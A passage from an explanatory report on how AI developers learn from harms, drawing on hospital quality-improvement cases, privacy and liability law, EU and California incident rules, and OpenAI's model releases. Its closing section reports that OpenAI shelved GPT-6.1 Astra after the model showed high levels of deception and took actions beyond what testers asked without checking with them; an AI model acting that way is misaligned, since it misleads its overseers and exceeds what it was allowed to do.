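OpenAI's handling of Doe's own report is harder to excuse. When she reported the harassment, the company already had a record of the ban and its correspondence with the man. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had the warning and the power to respond, but failed to act.

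Her case also shows a limit of user feedback. The man seems to have been delighted with ChatGPT, which he said had scored him as a "level 10 in sanity". His ratings and follow-up messages would have suggested that he was satisfied. She had reason to complain, but she had no conversation to rate.

### When the records belong to someone else

OpenAI held most of the evidence in these cases. When evidence is split among several organizations, they may never piece together a warning. Connected Health Cities, a £20 million programme in northern England, had this problem when it tried to build four learning health systems at once.

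The programme began in January 2016 with money from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care, and was meant to last three years. Universities, companies and parts of the National Health Service (NHS) worked together in Greater Manchester, Yorkshire, the North West Coast, and the North East and North Cumbria. Each region had to link patient records and use them to improve at least two kinds of care. Greater Manchester, for example, chose antibiotic prescribing and stroke treatment.

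Steels, Ainsworth and van Staa (2020), in *Implementation of a “real‐world” learning health system*, evaluated eight of the 16 or more projects in 2018. They carried out 59 interviews, surveyed 31 staff and read the project documents. Everyone they interviewed complained about time. Contracts and hiring had run late, and permission to share data took from three months to two years, which could be most of a project's duration.

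Projects that had permission to use data didn't always receive it. In three regions, some of the necessary records existed only on paper, a few of them as carbon copies. Two projects had paid for data that hadn't arrived. Some hospital trusts were reluctant to hand over records even after everyone had approved the release. One interviewee described an endless cycle in which senior managers agreed, middle managers stopped the work, and any change to the plan caused another delay.

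Only one of the four regions began with senior staff in clearly defined roles and a project manager for each project, and it made faster progress. That fits the finding that feedback to doctors works better with a specific plan, although a comparison of so few regions can't rule out other explanations. Staff were on short contracts, and by December 2018 more than half had left because the funding was ending. Those who remained had to choose which work to finish.

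Nobody had collected baseline data when the programme started, so it would have been hard to prove that even a successful project had improved care. Partway through the evaluation, the department changed the programme's objectives and extended it to the end of 2019, and Steels and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on patients. The programme still left behind shared data infrastructure and agreements that later projects could use. One participant said a project had gone from start to rollout in 18 months, compared with the 17 years often quoted for medical research.

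An AI developer keeps its records in one place, but it could easily repeat some of the other mistakes, such as getting approval only from the top or assigning a long-running problem to people who will soon leave.

### Developer and deployer

Developers face scattered evidence when another company builds a product on their model. Suppose the man with the imaginary forklift licence had written his application on a recruitment website that uses another firm's model. The site may have instructed the model to stress practical qualifications, its search software may have pulled in a line from another applicant's CV, or the model may tend to invent licences for anyone.

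The website's staff can check the first two explanations, but they see only their own users. The developer could check the third by comparing many customers, but it may not know that anything is wrong, because its monitoring software can't easily tell a well-written letter with a false licence from one with a real licence.

Naveed and colleagues divide a system like an AI assistant into five layers: data preparation, the model, any agent software that plans steps and uses tools, the servers, and the application people use. A fault in one layer may first appear in another. None of the 94 sources they reviewed described monitoring that covered the whole system, which helps explain why so many reported trouble finding root causes.

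A model's developer and the company deploying it could pool their evidence, but Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were unsure when a deploying company should report a problem to the developer, or when a developer should notify its customers. One attendee at their workshops didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Logs may also contain personal data, and the developer may have promised its business customers not to share them.

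Some use is also invisible to the deploying company. When employees ask an assistant work questions from a personal account, their employer has no record of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no central operator to monitor them, and a developer can't recall a faulty copy.

OpenAI had an early warning in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when its language model powered the companion app Replika. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their Replika companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on public forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

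At OpenAI, Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

That dealt with one customer and one kind of content, but not with the more general finding that vulnerable people would confide in a model that could give them dangerous answers. This finding later applied just as much to ChatGPT. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

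### Hindsight and false alarms

All these warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Court filings make the problem worse because they describe warnings that came before harm. If OpenAI restored a hundred other accounts in August 2025 and no harm followed, those decisions wouldn't have led to lawsuits.

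In their own reports, companies tend to favor material that reflects well on them, as Adler points out in a passage that Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes.

It is fairer to judge people by what they knew at the time. By that standard, OpenAI's slow response to the March emails is the easiest to forgive, because famous chief executives often get strange emails. The handling of Brooks's complaint is the hardest to forgive, because an employee called it a critical failure at the time.

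False alarms are a better defence for failing to act on warnings. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 504,000 people, but it would also flag nearly 8 million others, so 94% of its alarms would be false. Reviewing each week's alarms would take about 35,000 full-time staff at ten minutes per alarm.

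But a company can learn whether a problem is growing without following up every alarm. A random sample of 1,000 users flagged by this detector would contain about 60 real cases. If the number of affected people doubled, the sample would contain about 110. Four people could review the sample in a week, so the work of checking false alarms is not a good reason to skip the review.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Suggesting a break to a healthy user wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken ban may cut someone off from their work, and a mistaken call to the police could put them in danger. A developer can therefore take mild steps on weak evidence and leave drastic ones to a person who has read the conversation.

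False alarms are also less of a problem among people who have already complained. Suppose 5% of people who report serious psychological harm show the signs the detector is designed to flag. Among 1,000 people who report such harm, it would flag 45 of the 50 real cases and about ten of the others, so more than four in five alarms would be correct. Brooks had already written in and offered his transcripts, and running the classifiers on them would have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

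## What do privacy, research and liability laws allow or require?

Allan Brooks had offered OpenAI his transcripts, so privacy was no reason to leave them unread. Most people a company could learn from have not offered theirs, so it matters what the law allows. Hospitals have argued about this for decades, because US rules treat improving care and doing research on patients as separate activities.

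### Quality improvement or research?

The US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most such research in advance, and researchers normally need each participant's informed consent.

Quality improvement that isn't research doesn't need the ethics review or informed consent that US rules can require for research. According to guidance from the US health department, HHS, a group of hospitals isn't doing research if it adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks its records to see whether errors fell. The hospitals may be doing research if they introduce an untested procedure and collect results to establish how well it works. Whether they intend to publish doesn't determine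 whether the work is research.

HHS says to ask, in order, whether a project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it qualifies for an exemption, and whether HHS funds it or otherwise has authority over it. A project that only analyses records already stripped of identities has no human subjects in the legal sense, so the last two questions don't arise.

NYU Langone's test of phone calls shows how hard the first question can be to answer. The hospital assigned patients almost at random and published the result, as researchers do, but it wanted to know whether its own calls were worth making.

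### The Keystone checklist

In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began using a short checklist for central venous catheters, tubes that carry drugs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. It listed well-established steps, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Peter Pronovost and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used federal money to design the programme, called Keystone, and worked with the Michigan Health & Hospital Association to introduce it.

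*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports the results from 103 units. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. For 100 patients who each have a catheter for ten days, that means one or two infections instead of about eight. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections by then.

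There was no control group, so some of the fall in infections might have happened anyway. But the fall was large and it lasted. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* followed 90 of the original 103 units until three years after they introduced the checklist.

The review board at Johns Hopkins had exempted the project from full review. Soon after the results came out, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) received an anonymous complaint, according to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*. In July, OHRP (2007) found that Keystone was research on human subjects and that Johns Hopkins had run it without proper review or consent.

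Much of the evidence came from the team's paperwork. The application listed hypotheses, and someone had ticked the box for human subjects research on the grant form. The board had exempted the project as a study of existing data, although the team applied in September 2003 and didn't start collecting its data until March 2004. OHRP counted hospital staff as research subjects, along with the patients.

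The hospital association then advised hospitals to suspend all Keystone activities until a review board approved them, as OHRP (2007) acknowledged in a second letter that November. The New York Times covered the dispute, and OHRP replied in January that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*.

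A month later, OHRP (2008) closed the case. By then the checklist had been shown to work, hospitals were using it for purely clinical reasons, and Johns Hopkins received only data that did not identify patients. The work therefore no longer counted as research on human subjects. OHRP added that even the original project would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent.

OHRP objected to research without review but did not ban the checklist. The hospital association advised hospitals to stop using it, and for a hospital that followed this advice, the effect was much the same as a ban. OHRP's letters don't show how many hospitals stopped using the checklist or whether infections rose. A hospital that had adopted the same checklist on its own, and counted infections only for its own use, would have needed no review.

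### Does the distinction protect patients?

Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues (2015), in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, argue that nobody can reliably tell quality improvement from research. Rigorous methods don't distinguish them, because a health plan about to introduce a programme nationwide has good reason to run a randomized trial first. General applicability doesn't distinguish them either, because managers who try something in a few clinics usually hope it will work in others, while a conventional drug trial may exclude so many patients with other illnesses that its results apply to few patients in ordinary care. Asking project leaders what they intend only encourages them to give the answer that avoids a review.

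They think this overprotects patients in low-risk research and underprotects them in projects that managers call improvement. They propose a one-page summary for every project of either kind. A trained reviewer would approve it or refer it to a committee, normally within a few days and at most a week.

They would also waive consent for most low-risk projects, because asking for it can defeat a project's purpose. For example, a trial of ways to reach people overdue for cancer screening would lose many of them if each had to agree first.

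Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018) defend the distinction between research and service improvement in *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*. They argue that research exposes people to risk at least partly for the benefit of others, so somebody independent should check that the risk is acceptable. Their example is a trial of a surgical safety checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, which an ethics committee had treated as service improvement. The trial set out to change how surgeons worked, and its results could have made some of them look substandard. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their manager wants them to take part.

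The two positions are closer than they seem. Goldstein and colleagues accept a quick review for low-risk studies, and sometimes a waiver of consent. They differ from Fiscella and colleagues mainly in finding no compelling argument that patients have a duty to contribute to a health system's learning, as Fiscella and colleagues believe.

Health system leaders and patients also see the problem differently. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* reviews studies of trials that researchers build into ordinary care. The leaders said that ethics review often delayed or discouraged low-risk research, but US patients disliked the idea of being included without their knowledge, even when the risk was low. *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* warns that judging improvement work only by the ethics of research can weaken the duty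 to improve care.

Keystone partly supports both positions. The confusion over categories did real damage, but a proper review at the start would probably have been quick.

### Most AI developers are exempt from this debate

The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government funds or conducts, or that an institution has promised to run under the rule. A private company's self-funded research usually falls outside it.

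Facebook, for example, changed how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a study published in 2014. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the paper. The journal later printed an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reproduced. The journal accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have respected the principles of informed consent and opting out.

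An AI developer doesn't normally need a review board's permission to run an A/B test. It could withhold a correction from a random group of users to measure the correction's effect. A hospital with federal funding might have to justify a similar test to a committee. This freedom makes it easier for the developer to learn from such tests, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to ask whether users in the control group are at risk.

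### Personal data under European law

Privacy law is a bigger obstacle for developers. Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning health care systems*, point out that when a health system only analyses its routine records, the main risk to patients is loss of privacy. The records may leak, or someone may use them for a purpose that conflicts with the patient's values. Conversations with an assistant carry both risks.

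The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most of a job application. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses the data for, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or the company's legitimate interests, as long as the person's interests don't outweigh these. It generally can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one, and it must not keep data in identifiable form longer than the purpose requires.

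Suppose the man with the imaginary forklift licence lives in Germany. The company can process his letter to provide the service he asked for, and it can read his complaint because he sent it to be read. Training the next model on his letter is a different purpose and needs its own justification.

Health data have extra protection, so a company relying on a legitimate interest to process them also needs a further ground, such as explicit consent. This affects monitoring because the conversations that would reveal most about psychological harm are likely to contain a lot of health data.

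For ordinary personal data, developers often rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that this practice has been legally contested. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a proposal to write it into the GDPR, for both developing and operating AI. If "operating" has its ordinary meaning, the change would help companies monitor their assistants as well as train them.

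EU governments would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that the Digital Omnibus proposal creates "massive loopholes for AI". The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments.

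### What companies promise their users

Companies also limit themselves through their terms of service, which they revise often. These were the main arrangements at the end of 2025:

| Company | Does it train on consumer chats? | How long does it keep them? | Does it train on business data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
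| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | Up to five years for users who allow training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Not by default |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns off the activity setting | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Not without permission |

There are exceptions for legal and safety reasons. The business column covers company accounts and paid access through an API, which other firms use to build a model into their own software.

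Short retention protects users but makes diagnosis harder. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a fault 60 days after it began, the conversations that would show when it began are gone. The company can partly avoid this by keeping counts instead of conversations. A weekly count of the word "goblin", for example, would show a rise in its use without preserving anyone's messages, but only if the company had decided to track that word beforehand.

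Under these terms, OpenAI and Anthropic could also train on a conversation that a user had rated, such as with a thumbs-down, even if the user had opted out of training. Users rate responses rarely and complain in their next message far more often, but a company has a clearer right to use the ratings.

Business customers have good reason to keep their data out of training, since a model might repeat their trade secrets. But a contract that forbids training may still allow the developer to scan for abuse, so the developer could find a fault in conversations it can't train on. It would then have to reproduce the fault with other data, such as invented examples or consumer chats, to correct the model.

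### Who is missing from OpenAI's sample

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study that replayed past conversations with an unreleased model, shows how much these limits can exclude. Its main sample came only from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the programming tool Codex.

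They also left out conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them. So the law and the company's promises don't explain every gap. If the job applicant had uploaded his old CV instead of pasting it in, his conversation would have been missing even if his privacy settings had allowed its use.

The researchers acknowledge that their estimates best represent the traffic they included. They separately studied agents that OpenAI uses internally, but those results don't show how the model behaves for a bank or a hospital.

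This can bias an estimate badly. Suppose a fault affects 10 in every 100,000 included conversations and 50 in every 100,000 excluded ones, and excluded conversations make up 40% of the total. The true rate would be 26 in 100,000 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50), more than twice the rate in the sample. These numbers are invented, and the bias could just as well go the other way. A larger sample from the same group of users wouldn't reveal the bias.

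Removing names and account details, as OpenAI did automatically, reduces the risk to users but makes it harder to connect one person's conversations over several weeks. Brooks's case, for example, made sense only as a whole. A company could let a small safety team see linked conversations under strict controls and give everyone else only totals.

### Is it safer not to know?

A written record of a fault may end up in court. A US negligence case depends partly on whether the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. If it knew and carried on anyway, a court may also award punitive damages. Some lawyers would therefore prefer that employees avoid phrases like "a critical failure" in emails. OpenAI's support agent used that phrase in an email to Brooks, and his lawyers quoted it in their complaint.

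But a company can't protect itself simply by staying ignorant, because a court can find that it should have known. Users also keep their own copies of conversations, which outsiders can analyse, as Adler did with Brooks's conversations. And good records can help a defendant show that it took reasonable care.

US evidence rules also offer some protection to companies that fix problems. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. But courts have often admitted the internal investigation that led to the repair, so the rule gives less protection to diagnosis, the stage where many feedback loops stall.

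Hospitals have more protection. A 2005 federal law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, lets them send error reports to specialist safety organizations, and claimants mostly can't obtain those reports. The law doesn't cover AI developers. A similar privilege might encourage them to be more candid. But hospitals still miss a great deal of harm, often because staff don't think of it as harm, so fear of lawsuits is at most part of the reason harm goes unreported.

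### Allegations against OpenAI and Anthropic

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The states have yet to prove their case, and the filing itself is not evidence of what OpenAI knew.

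An allegation that a company misled the public is much easier to prove if its own internal records contradict its advertising. A company that has found a serious fault can reduce its legal risk by fixing the fault, warning users, or at least no longer claiming that the product is safe.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC can subpoena evidence without having concluded that anyone broke the law.

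An earlier FTC case suggests that failing to monitor can also be a legal risk. In 2023 the agency accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without tracking how often the system identified the wrong person. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. No court tested the allegations, but the settlement gave other companies little reason to think they would be safer if they didn't measure error rates.

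Europe is moving towards liability rules that depend less on what a company knew. A new EU Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The maker can also be liable for failing to provide a safety update that was within its control.

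On balance, recording a fault is legally risky mainly for a company that then does nothing about it. That still creates a perverse incentive, because a company that expects not to act on faults has a reason not to look for them.

### Europe's duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within ten days if someone has died. Article 20 requires them to correct, withdraw or disable a system that doesn't comply with the Act.

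Whether a general assistant is high-risk depends largely on what it is for. Screening job applications for an employer qualifies, but helping someone write one doesn't. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a recruitment website that turns a general model into a screening tool assumes the provider's obligations. The website would then have to monitor a system whose weights it may be unable to change.

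Lawmakers amended the EU AI Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they can have little practical effect on these products until the rules take effect.

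The rules may change again before they take effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes lawmakers for giving themselves more time without fixing those demands.

The delay doesn't cover the separate rules for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

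The code suggests monitoring methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The deadline for a first report on an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. With these reports, a regulator can at least see which incidents remain open, which outsiders usually can't do now.

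But the code mainly covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. An invented forklift licence is far too minor to qualify. Brooks's experience might qualify as serious harm to mental health, but OpenAI would first have to recognize it as an incident that its model had probably caused. The support team would need to pass his email to someone who knew the reporting rules, and his complaint stalled at about that point.

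### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Any company that trains such a model must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

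The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Most of the harm that users of assistants have reported would fall far below these thresholds, even if the same fault affected thousands of them separately.

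The law requires the state to set up a way for members of the public to report incidents directly, which could still be a useful model for reporting lesser faults. Brooks instead had to rely on the company he was complaining about.

### Approving corrections in advance

Laws that require a company to check a product before selling it can slow down repairs if every change needs another approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had this problem with medical devices that use AI. Congress partly solved it in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

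A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as each version passes the tests in the plan.

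This addresses the objection that retraining a model invalidates the checks on the old one. The regulator approves the method of checking, and the manufacturer applies it to each new version. The manufacturer must also decide beforehand what counts as an improvement, which makes it harder to change that standard after seeing the results.

General assistants don't need FDA authorization unless their makers intend them for a medical purpose, but a developer could write a similar plan voluntarily, or a business customer could ask for one in its contract. The plan might let the developer adjust a filter within fixed limits, provided the rate of wrongly blocked conversations stayed below a stated figure in later use. It would work less well for faults that nobody could have foreseen, such as OpenAI's goblins. The FDA's version doesn't cover changes that the manufacturer failed to foresee.

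## Who benefits from correcting an assistant, and who bears the cost?

The developer pays to write a change control plan and to run every test it requires, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, such as an employer who no longer receives job applications with invented licences. Hospitals have a similar problem, and researchers have estimated its cost.

### When complications pay

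Many US hospitals and doctors are paid under fee-for-service, meaning they charge for each service they provide. As AcademyHealth explains, they earn more when they provide more services, and a patient whose operation has gone wrong needs many more of them.

Sunil Eappen and colleagues measured the effect in *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013). Of 34,256 surgical patients, 1,820 (5.3%) had at least one major complication. After the variable costs of care, a privately insured patient brought in $16,936 without complications and $55,953 with them. For Medicare patients, the difference was only $1,749.

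Suppose a hospital spends $200,000 on a programme that prevents 20 complications among privately insured patients. On these figures, it also gives up about $780,000 (20 × $39,017), while the insurers avoid paying for the extra care. Eappen told Harvard (2013) that "reducing harm and improving quality is perversely penalized" in American health care.

That calculation probably overstates the loss. Patients who have complications are often already sicker, so the hospital might have earned more from them anyway. Preventing a complication also frees a bed. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes* cites an estimate that complications lengthen a hospital stay by 9.7 days. If a hospital with a waiting list could treat two more privately insured patients in that time, it would earn about $34,000 from them and lose only about $5,000 by preventing the complication. The penalty is therefore worst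 for hospitals with spare beds.

Different payment rules can reverse the incentive, giving a hospital a financial reason to prevent complications. In *From morbidity reduction to cost-effectiveness*, a study of keyhole liver surgery, the hospital received about €7,000 more for a patient with severe complications but spent about €17,000 more. Its median profit fell by €6,640. These are medians, so they don't subtract exactly.

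In 2008, Medicare tried to give hospitals a financial reason to prevent certain complications when it stopped paying them to treat preventable ones that patients developed during their stay. The rule covers 14 conditions, including objects surgeons leave inside patients and infections after some operations. Yet *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes* notes that, more than ten years later, little was known about whether the rule had improved surgical care.

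Even a project that would pay for itself has to compete for money and staff. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* points out that a hospital may have to fund work on surgical complications at the expense of its other improvement programmes.

### After the grant

Learning health systems often avoid this competition by finding outside money. For example, a trustee paid for NYU Langone's first A/B tests. Connected Health Cities had government funding, but lost staff as it ran out. Records and methods may outlast a grant, but someone's regular budget then has to pay the people who use them.

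In *A framework for value-creating learning health systems*, Menear, Blanchette and colleagues (2019) in Quebec examined 37 examples of such systems to find out what they need. They list incentive schemes and lasting funding among the necessary supports, along with expertise, technology and law, but warn that none of these is sufficient alone.

Hardie, Horton and colleagues (2022) surveyed 109 experts and studied 16 cases for *Developing learning health systems in the UK*. They want learning to be part of routine work, and they recommend, among other things, longer-term funding for the organizations with the least developed technology and protected staff time for learning. Without protected time, a nurse may have to give up her evening to study last month's errors after a full shift.

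### What an invented licence costs the company

An AI developer can pay for corrections from its own revenue but may have little financial reason to. Suppose an assistant invents qualifications in 100,000 job applications a year, each from a different user who pays $20 a month. The false claims in each application waste an average of $20 worth of the applicant's and employers' time, a total harm of $2 million. One applicant in 100 notices, and one in ten of those cancels. The developer loses 100 subscribers, or $24,000 a year in revenue.

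If it costs $300,000 to find the cause, correct the reward model and measure the result, the repair is well worth making for everyone taken together, but the company loses money on it. If half the applicants noticed the fault, the company would lose 5,000 subscribers and $1.2 million a year at the same cancellation rate, and it would fix the fault at once. The harm is the same in both cases, but the company's decision depends on how many paying customers can see it.

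These numbers are invented, but practitioners at the NIST workshops described similar pressures. According to Rao and colleagues, one attendee said that developers need customers' support to build monitoring, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Another said that neither the companies that make AI nor those that deploy it have enough reason to worry about harm to people. Attendees also complained of a habit of moving fast and breaking things, even where mistakes have serious consequences.

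Monitoring is expensive, especially when an agent works on a long task or a person has to check the results. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who expect developers to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", so that they can still follow what their agents are doing. A developer that refuses this trade-off can sell a better or cheaper product, at least until something goes wrong.

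Internal procedures add to the burden. One attendee described waiting months for permission to run field studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules, and months more before a new employee could start. Models can change several times during such delays, so the study may describe a product that no longer exists.

Attendees also saw few incentives to report incidents. A developer that publishes a serious fault helps its rivals avoid the same mistake and gives journalists a story and claimants' lawyers evidence. Keeping quiet does the developer much less harm, even when the information would be useful to others.

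Rewarding staff for better safety figures can improve the figures without making the assistant safer. For example, a team that earns a bonus for reducing thumbs-down ratings might make the button harder to find. Attendees raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

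Nobody at the workshops measured how much any of these pressures delayed a repair. But the accounts suggest, as a hypothesis to test against real cases, that feedback loops close fastest when a problem affects usage or revenue.

### GPT-4o comes back in three days

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users' work routines no longer worked, while others missed GPT-4o's personality. One user, who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression, called the change a bait-and-switch in a post that received 10,000 upvotes.

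By Sunday, Sam Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) reports that Altman later called the launch botched.

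OpenAI plainly had money at stake, since subscribers were cancelling, as Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. It restored GPT-4o only for paying users. According to BTW Media, free users had to stay with GPT-5, and how long the old models remained would depend on demand. VentureBeat reports that within days OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in every paying user's menu by default, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

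In March, Altman received emails about ChatGPT's strange influence on some users. OpenAI took about five months to release a correction, the less flattering GPT-5, but only three days to let paying users opt out of it.

This comparison fits the hypothesis, because many of the people in danger in March were delighted with ChatGPT and had no reason to cancel. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI could restore GPT-4o by switching an existing model back on, whereas it had to train GPT-5. The cost of computing may also explain why free users didn't get the old model back. According to VentureBeat, that cost is why OpenAI kept another model, GPT-4.5, for its most expensive individual plan.

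The return of GPT-4o was a correction for some users but not for others. It restored a working tool to people whose routines had broken, but it also returned the model to people whose delusions it had been encouraging. People with the power to act heard the complaint and responded quickly, but the speed of their response isn't evidence that it made users safer.

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026. On 29 January it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026). It said that the earlier complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounded, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

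The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. That is still a small share, so less business was at stake this time, although the protest was similar. The outcome therefore fits the hypothesis again, but it fits equally well with OpenAI's explanation that the newer models now offered what people had missed.

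### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap a model release is harder to explain by revenue. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but dropped the plan after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

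Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a clear commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Jasper Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. No customer had used the model, so none had complained about it, and OpenAI would have released it if short-term revenue had decided the matter.

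Jackson is unconvinced that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had begun to react badly to talk about safety. Some people would suspect one because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. The decision also followed others like it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had described new safeguards that would guide the pace of its work, citing a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that an Astra model might reach its "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

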